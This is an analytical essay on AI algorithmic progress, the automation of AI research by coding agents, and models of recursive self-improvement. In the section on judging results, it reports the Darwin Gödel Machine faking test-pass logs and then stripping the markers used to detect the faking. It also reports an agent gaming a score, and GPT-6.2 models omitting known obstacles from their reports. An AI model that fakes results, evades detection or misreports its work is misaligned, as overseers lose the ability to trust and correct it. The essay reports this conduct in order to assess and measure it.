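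The MIRI figures are probably too high for design alone for other reasons too. Later models more often think at length before they answer, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* point out that developers may have prepared later models better for the benchmarks. Trend lines through a few record-setting models are also very noisy. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that, taken literally, this would imply progress of 5¹²×, or 244 million-fold, a year. But some levels without the most doubtful models still gave 16× to 26×, so oddities like this don't fully explain the high figures.

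Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models from both leaders and followers. They used training compute, release date and developer to explain the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Methods that spread through the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3× to 4× a year. Developers' own techniques also affected efficiency, as did differences between models from the same company. After adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

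Mertens and colleagues, however, attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Below the frontier, the major developers cut the compute needed to reach a modest score 50-fold. This evidence suggests that companies have used better design mainly to improve small models, and that the best models relied mostly on very large amounts of compute.

The frontier result depends on which models are compared. The comparison runs from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and compute grows nearly 5,000-fold between them. At 5× a year, it would have grown about 25-fold in two years. OpenAI had already released a stronger model than Llama 2, GPT-4, in March 2023, and starting the comparison there would have left less progress to attribute to compute. The data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new.

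| Estimate | Data | Gain from design per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023, predicting text | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025, one benchmark | 3× to 4×, shared methods only |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, cheapest models at each level | 16× to 60×, catching up |

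Epoch AI's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, including the later stages of training that most of these studies capture poorly. As a fairly direct check, the study compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which came out five years earlier. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a widely used knowledge test, which implies 2× to 5× a year.

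This disagreement greatly affects forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of chips and researchers stayed fixed. It never did when he assumed rates of efficiency progress in the lowest fifth of the plausible range, but it did 85% of the time when he assumed rates in the highest fifth.

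### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better design saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by asking which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

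Most individual changes, such as a better way of encoding word order or of keeping the numbers in the network stable, saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7×, but the changes overlapped and together saved only 7.9×. Adding published estimates for changes that couldn't be tested, including better data, brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained at small scale.

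They found most of it when they trained the designs at several sizes. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, can look back directly at any earlier word. Both improve with more compute, but the transformer improves faster. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one.

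A little algebra shows why the gap keeps widening. Suppose the old design's error falls as C^(−p) when compute C grows, and the new design's error falls faster, as C^(−q), with C measured from the point where the two are equally good. The new design then matches the old one with less compute by a factor of

f(C) = C^(1 − p/q)

If p is 0.07 and q is 0.10, the saving doubles every time compute grows tenfold. In this hypothetical case, a design that saves a factor of 5 at 10¹⁶ FLOP saves a factor of 320 at 10²² FLOP, without any new discoveries.

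Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The balance between model size and training data changed because of research on how to spend a larger compute budget. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small runs, but the imbalance gets worse as the budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed each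 piece of advice while it was current, which nobody can check for many of the models.

On these figures, 88% of the gain came from two changes whose value depends on scale. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels, so much of the measured gain from its design appeared only because developers kept buying chips. With a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from all the changes might be only about 20×, which is less than chips gained over ten years under Moore's law.

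The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The series' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% every year, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its rate of progress measured against them is zero.

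The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the result. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930×, about twice the present figure. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total when they varied the difference between the slopes by 25% either way, but they concede that more careful tuning could have made the LSTM scale better. Another Epoch AI article, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, puts the transformer's advantage at 10× to 50× at large scale, well below 352×, but supports the claim that the benefit of some methods grows with compute.

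The total also leaves part of the older estimate unexplained, since it corresponds to 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023 rather than 2.8×. The study didn't test changes in data, and the period it covers ends before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI and others equate the training of those models with roughly a tenfold gain in compute on some tests.

If the main result holds, it weakens the simple formula for effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative, in which better methods raise a model's capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. A company with fixed compute could then automate all its research, discover excellent methods, and gain little from them until it had more chips. Real methods lie somewhere between this and the simple formula. Epoch AI concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration on existing hardware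 is less likely than earlier models suggested, though it doesn't rule one out. A search for new ideas might find methods that save compute at every scale, or architectures that scale better than the transformer, as the transformer scaled better than the LSTM.

### Better data

The other large part of "design" is training data. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar architectures, yet progress of 10× a year would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) attributes most such gains to better training data. Meta's Llama 2 was trained mainly on web pages with little filtering. It may know more than newer models about obscure forum posts, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam questions.

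Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended. For the 2025 collection, developers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

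Both recipes were transformers, so the modest 3.7× fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that architectural changes other than the transformer saved little at small scale. The 2025 recipe and the 2025 text together gained 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, well below the 44× expected from multiplying their separate savings of 3.7× and 12.0×. Patel and Han regard the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because their effects on the test score roughly add up, but their compute savings clearly overlap.

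Data may also matter less as models grow. Patel and Han suspect that a small model benefits more from careful selection because it has little capacity to waste, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. They add that many changes in architecture kept huge training runs from failing, and a test on small models doesn't measure that benefit. Their experiment left out synthetic data and text that people write specifically for training, both of which leading companies now use.

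Recursive self-improvement is easier if progress comes from better data than if it depends on rare inventions like the transformer. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that an automated researcher could make many of these data improvements by changing the data, training a model and looking at the result. This method still needs compute for experiments, and the amount of internet text to filter is limited.

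### The Bitter Lesson, DeepSeek and GPT-5

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on what researchers know about chess, Go, speech or vision. People who think that only compute matters often cite it, but Sutton's claim is about which designs win, and it assumes that someone has to find them. The transformer fits this claim well because its advantage comes from how it uses more compute. The history of text filtering, where a trained program has replaced Reddit votes, fits it too.

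DeepSeek became the standard example for the opposite view, that clever engineering had made huge budgets unnecessary. In December 2024 it reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it later built R1, took 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many commentators took this figure as proof, although DeepSeek itself pointed out that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

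Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly on trend, since he thought the cost of a given capability was falling about 4× a year. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he described V3 as close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. If Sonnet cost $30 million, a model of its level should have cost about $9.4 million to $13.4 million 7 to 10 months later. DeepSeek's $5.6 million was lower, but Amodei considered V3 weaker than Sonnet. He was also arguing for export controls on chips to China, so he had a reason to play down the achievement. But the faster estimates above support him. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year, the expected cost would be $4.4 million to $7.8 million, and at MIRI's 60×, DeepSeek's $5.6 million would be higher than expected. Epoch AI suggests that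 distillation may have helped R1 approach OpenAI's o1 so quickly, in addition to ordinary progress in design.

GPT-5 is harder to explain by compute alone because it came from a company at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives GPT-5 a score of 2.65 in its high-effort setting and GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. With the study's average value of k, GPT-4.5's recipe would have needed about 28 times more training compute to match GPT-5's score.

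Part of that 28-fold gain came from inference compute, because GPT-5 is a reasoning model tested in its high-effort setting and GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model. The comparison still shows that, at least once, a leading developer could make a year's worth of progress without a larger training run by adopting a new kind of training that still took little compute to expand.

Nobody outside the companies can repeat this comparison for the newest models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their leading systems and there are no reliable public estimates for the closed models of 2026. The 5× trend and the estimates of progress in design are therefore based on earlier models. Those estimates describe research that people did mostly without AI, before Claude led a quarter of the model research at Anthropic.

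## Which parts of AI research AI systems now do

A research project at an AI company has roughly five stages: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running and monitoring the experiment, and judging the value of the result. AI agents now write much of the code and can usually monitor a run without help. People still choose nearly all the questions and do much of the judging, which limits how much faster the whole project can go.

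### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

The most detailed figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November on how its researchers use coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that can write and run programs, read their output and use it to continue working. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded without help on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

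Success depends heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, give more of the breakdown. The rows in this table overlap because some are broad categories and others are single kinds of task.

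| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The agents do best at reading something and reporting on it, and worst at building things that other systems will depend on. Their weakest area is inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models on thousands of chips. This code has to be both fast and correct, and a small mistake can affect every user.

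An AI classifier reviews the agents' sessions and decides whether each task succeeded, as OpenAI explained in *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. The September figures also counted tasks that succeeded with human help. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

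OpenAI warns that the improvement since March may partly reflect a change in the tasks that researchers hand over. This could bias the trend in either direction. The success rate will rise, even if the model stays the same, when researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that. But if researchers trust a better model with harder problems, those problems will lower the rate and hide some of the model's improvement. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to give its March and October models the same set of tasks.

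A 46% success rate also saves less than 46% of a researcher's time, because the researcher has to explain each task and check the result. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, explaining and checking take half an hour, and the researcher redoes the whole task if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, which is hardly an improvement. At 46% it is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, which makes the researcher 1.4 times as fast. But if explaining and checking take an hour and a half, the expected time at 46% is 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task by hand.

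OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents worthwhile, because their use of them has grown very quickly. At list prices, which are presumably higher than OpenAI's own costs, the median researcher used about $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Over 250 working days, the October rate would come to $600,000 a year. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day in October, about twice as much as in September. According to Infobae (2026), agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. About two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest times.

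These figures measure how much AI is used in research, not how much research it produces. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. This shows that staff value the tools, but it doesn't measure how much the tools speed up research.

### Who comes up with the ideas

In September, OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by stage of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Comparing amounts of text understates the role of planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while a program takes thousands of lines. Identifying who had the ideas that ended up in a finished model is more informative.

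OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central and said models had only helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Infobae reports that another had the main idea himself, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those responsible for post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

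These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to assign credit for an idea that came out of a conversation. But the change within one release cycle is noticeable. It happened in pre-training, where a better design can raise the effective compute of everything built on it. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability from outside in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the experiment Salvaggio described. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training, and the researchers who had written them could judge the new work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers rejected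 both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the researchers knew they were grading an AI's work. But the agents chose poor hypotheses, which fits what OpenAI's staff report about weak research judgement.

Agents look far more inventive when their results can be scored. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem from alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, and each method was scored by how much of the performance gap between the two models it closed. Anthropic's researchers had closed 23% of the gap in a week of work on existing methods. The agents closed 97% after five more days and about 800 hours of combined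 work, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

That comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they worked far more hours than the people did. People also gave each agent a different rough starting point, since agents without one tended to settle on the same few ideas. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The method had worked on the small models the agents used in their experiments, and the same problem of scale makes laboratory gains in design hard to interpret.

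### Writing the code

AI has helped with coding for longer than with any other stage of AI research, and coding has also had the best-controlled test. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster, so staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be unreliable.

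METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers who had also been in the first study took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models speed programmers up meaningfully. The measured speedups are probably too low, because some programmers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, since the study might require them to do those tasks without it.

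Working with several agents at once also makes the measurements harder to interpret. If a programmer starts four agents and each finishes a task in an hour, a study that times single tasks records an hour for each and misses that the programmer got four times as much done. METR now considers its original trial design unreliable and is looking at other methods, including automated analysis of the agents' transcripts.

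AI companies also test their models on fixed programming problems. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude receives a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The score is the measured speed, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work, although Anthropic designed and ran the test itself. The starting program is also very inefficient. Engineers have spent years removing waste from the code that trains Claude, so the 52-fold gain doesn't mean that a similar gain is possible there.

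OpenAI ran five such tests for the system card, or safety report, of GPT-6.2. Zvi Mowshowitz describes them in his newsletter thezvi:

- Internal Research Debugging gives the model the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and asks what went wrong.
- KernelGen 1P asks for a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output.
- NanoGPT asks the model to cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
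- PostTrainBench Lite asks it to improve an already trained model at a given task, within fixed limits on time and compute.
- MLE-Bench Revised asks it to build a model from the data of a machine-learning competition, and OpenAI ranks the predictions against reference solutions.

The larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did well enough overall for OpenAI to place it at the "High" level for AI self-improvement, but the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. Mowshowitz points to a huge jump on NanoGPT, which he thinks is typical of how quickly AI goes from little help on a task to very helpful. NanoGPT is also the test closest to recursive self-improvement, since the AI scores higher by finding a better way to train a language model. But that language model is small, and in all five tests the AI is given a goal to aim for.

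### Systems that improve their own tools

Some systems have already used such scores to improve the machinery of AI itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, needs a person to provide a program and an automatic way of scoring it. It then works in a cycle:

1. It picks a few of the better programs found so far and shows them to Gemini, Google's language model.
2. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
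3. The system runs the new versions and scores them.
4. It stores the promising ones as starting points for later rounds.

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a calculation that takes up much of Gemini's training. The new code ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which freed an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. Gemini therefore helped speed up the training of later Gemini models, which is recursion of the weak kind. But the gain was small, and Google DeepMind noted that it would take months to feed back into a better AlphaEvolve. Even if Google found a 1% saving every month, training time would fall by only 11% in a year.

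The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI presented in the same month, rewrites its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible for real software, so the newer system tests its changes instead. It starts with a simple coding agent, which examines its own failures, proposes a change to the software around its language model and writes the new version. The new agent then attempts a set of programming problems, and the system adds it to an archive if it still works. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, even a mediocre one, because a change that doesn't help at first sometimes leads to one that does.

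After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the problems in its version of SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, up from 20%. It had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. The system did worse when the agent making the changes could not itself be changed, or when each round always built on the latest agent.

In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a loop in which a better agent does the next round of improvement. But the language model stayed the same throughout, so the system could improve only how the agent used the model's existing abilities. To keep improving indefinitely, such a system would also have to retrain the model, which takes far more compute than editing a program.

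In the newest work, one model directly edits another's weights, the numbers that training normally sets. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a known fault in a small language model and repaired it by editing the weights. The small model's score on a common mathematics test rose sixfold. Astra also recognised, from its weights alone, a model that could play the video game Pong. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, suspects that Astra could do this only because its training data included earlier experiments by people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. The models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself, and nobody has shown that the method works on models near the frontier.

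### Running experiments and judging the results

A large training run lasts weeks, and someone has to notice when a chip fails or the model suddenly stops learning. Agents have a 79% success rate, so they can cover many of the night shifts. They also help people whose experiments won't start. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold regular sessions for colleagues with technical problems. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

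OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number of experiments per person running them reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be due to agents. An agent that monitors a two-week training run saves somebody a great deal of attention, but the run still takes two weeks.

The last stage is to decide whether the result is true and worth building on. Staff told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and often produce sloppy work that a person has to review closely before anyone runs it at scale. TechRadar notes that finished work can look right but contain mistakes that take a long time to fix. This extra work is easy to miss in a success rate, because a researcher has to check the good results as well as the bad ones.

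Agents can also learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the work. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote a fake log that showed its tests passing when it had never run them. When its developers rewarded it for fixing this, one version removed the markers they used to detect the faking. In Anthropic's alignment experiment, an agent working on mathematics problems noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and had the strong model use it without consulting the weak one. This improved the score without addressing the research problem. Both teams caught these tricks by reviewing what the agents had done, which gets harder as the agents produce more.

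The agents that Shi and colleagues used at Amazon noticed a misleading score, but they had a public leaderboard to compare it with. Most research questions have no such leaderboard, so a person has to judge the results instead.

### How far to trust the companies' figures

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Infobae reports that Claude did none of the measured tasks fully autonomously. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks of one length that researchers chose to delegate. An agent could succeed at half of its tasks even if researchers gave it only a small part of the work.

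Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and OpenAI's classifier is also an AI system. This is hard to avoid with so many sessions, but if a rater relies partly on what the agent reports, a model that leaves out problems will look more successful. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work. OpenAI limits the risk by counting only tasks for which it can find out what happened. Someone outside the company could measure the error by grading a random sample of the tasks by hand.

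Technology writer Ramez Naam thinks figures from Google and OpenAI count against forecasts of very fast progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he writes that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and the capabilities index are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

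Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times a generally skilled programmer, but an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even with a full tenfold adjustment, the benchmark would still overstate the length at OpenAI about threefold. Real tasks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as vague instructions or a broken tool. If 15% of tasks fail this way, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure for these failures and says his conclusions hold under other assumptions.

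The 16-minute figure also depends heavily on the choice of 80% as the required success rate. OpenAI's agents succeed 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their task length at 50% success is probably around two hours. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the required rate greatly changes the task length. The 50% figure is more relevant for work that somebody checks anyway, but strong recursion would require agents to work unchecked, and even 80% is far too low for that. Naam is right that agents are much less dependable at work than on benchmarks, but this is weak evidence about how useful they are to a researcher who reads their output.

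### Why doing most of the work doesn't multiply speed

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times faster. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, and it applies to any job with a part that won't speed up. Let p be the share of the original working time that AI affects, and s how many times faster that part becomes. The overall speed-up is

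S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster (p = 0.8, s = 10), that part takes 0.08 of the original total time and the rest still takes 0.2. The total is 0.28, so the work as a whole goes 1 / 0.28 = 3.6 times faster, and the part AI doesn't speed up now takes 71% of the total time. Once agents are fast, extending them to more of the work helps more than making them faster. Making the same 80% a hundred times faster raises the overall speedup only to 4.8, and no further gain in that part's speed can raise it above 5. Making 90% of the work ten times faster raises it to 5.3.

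For the five stages of a research project, the same rule says to divide each stage's share of the time by its own speed-up and add up what is left. The numbers here are invented, but they follow the pattern of the evidence:

| Stage | Share of time before | Speed-up | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | 10% | 1× | 10% |
| Designing the experiment | 15% | 1.5× | 10% |
| Writing the code | 35% | 5× | 7% |
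| Running and watching it | 25% | 1.25× | 20% |
| Judging the result | 15% | 1.5× | 10% |
| Whole project | 100% | 1.75× | 57% |

A fivefold speed-up in coding, the largest stage, makes the whole project 1.75 times faster. If the agents wrote all the code instantly, the project would still be only 2.0 times faster. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

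The p in the formula is a share of time, but companies usually report shares of tasks, text or code. An AI that writes 80% of a company's code may save much less than 80% of its programmers' time if they spend most of their day on other things. As a rough guide, if Claude's 26% were a share of working time and that time vanished completely, the work would still take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35. The true effect may be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work it does.

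Researchers change how they work when code takes little effort to produce, and Amdahl's formula doesn't account for this because it assumes a fixed mix of tasks. They can try twenty versions of an idea instead of thinking for a week about which one to try. They can also run several projects at once, so that more of them finish even though each takes as long as before. Both habits use agent labour in place of scarce human judgement, and the record number of experiments at OpenAI suggests that researchers there have started to work this way. But twenty versions need roughly twenty times the experiment compute of one, and somebody still has to decide which results to believe.

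## When faster research would compound and when it would fade

If AI agents could do all five stages of a research project as well as people, and no person set the pace, research would speed up at once, because a company could run far more agents than it has researchers. After that, each improvement in design would let the company run more or better agents on the same chips, so they would get more research done. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more research.

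### Papers and agents on a fixed set of chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought illustrate this with an imaginary company that makes progress by writing papers. Each agent writes one paper a month, and the number of chips never changes. The first two papers double the agents' efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many agents. The table compares two cases, one in which each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last and one in which it takes one and a half times as many.

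| Doubling | Agents at work | Papers (×3 each time) | Months | Papers (×1.5 each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both worlds. In the first, the difficulty triples while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. In the second, each doubling takes 25% less time than the one before. If the first takes two months, the total is 2 + 1.5 + 1.1 + ... = 8 months, so in theory the company completes infinitely many doublings in that time.

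The general rule needs two assumptions. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much research the company gets out of its chips, and let E be all the research effort that anyone has put in so far:

S = k · E^r

effort per year = c · S

Here k and c are constants, and r is the returns to research, the number of times S doubles when E doubles once. The length of each doubling follows in four steps:

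1. For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The new effort that a doubling takes is therefore 2^(1/r) times what the previous doubling took.
3. The agents supply effort twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. Progress slows if r is below 1, and if r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

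If r = 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, because the factor is 2^(−1/6) ≈ 0.89. The pace doubles after every six doublings. The times add up to 1 / (1 − 0.89), or about nine months, at which point the quantity that is doubling becomes infinite in the model.

With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. After the first month, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but the first five doublings still raise efficiency 32-fold in about 300 days. At r = 1.2, the same five take about 120 days. So even a loop that fades could bring a very fast year, starting from systems that can already do all the research. Eth and Davidson compare that year's gain to the current yearly rise in AI capacity from software and hardware together.

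No real process can follow the first case forever. A fixed set of chips does a fixed number of operations per second, and there must be some best possible use of them. As software approaches that limit, further research gains less and less, and r has to fall to zero. The doubling time in the formula also shrinks to days and then to seconds, but a company has to train each new model before using it. The formula reaches infinity in nine months, so it must stop being valid at some point before then, and r alone doesn't show how much progress there would be before it does.

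### Where the formula comes from

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, starts from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model, researchers produce new ideas, and the stock of existing ideas can make new ones easier or harder to find. The model explains why the economy grew at a roughly constant rate in the twentieth century even though the number of researchers grew exponentially. If ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires a steadily growing research workforce.

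*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors, tested this and found the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Sceptics such as Thorstad cite the result against an intelligence explosion, but ideas get harder to find at any value of r, including values well above 1. The chip industry got some twenty doublings from an eighteen-fold rise in effort, which is a little over four doublings, so its r is nearly 5. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though they think these may be somewhat too high.

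Chip progress did not become explosive despite an r of 5, because people did the research and faster chips did not add researchers. Bloom and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't settle whether faster AI research would compound. That depends on how steeply the difficulty rises and how much of each gain goes back into research.

### What the estimates of r rest on

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the work, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples in a year while effort doubles, r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the methods for doing this and warn that the results can be highly uncertain or unreliable. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates from Epoch AI, where the three worked:

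| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, compute needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |

The estimate for computer vision, which includes recognising objects in images, has the best data and comes closest to modern AI. Its 90% interval for r runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with both fading and explosion. The estimate also measures effort by the number of researchers, whose average ability may have changed over the period. A preliminary analysis at Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

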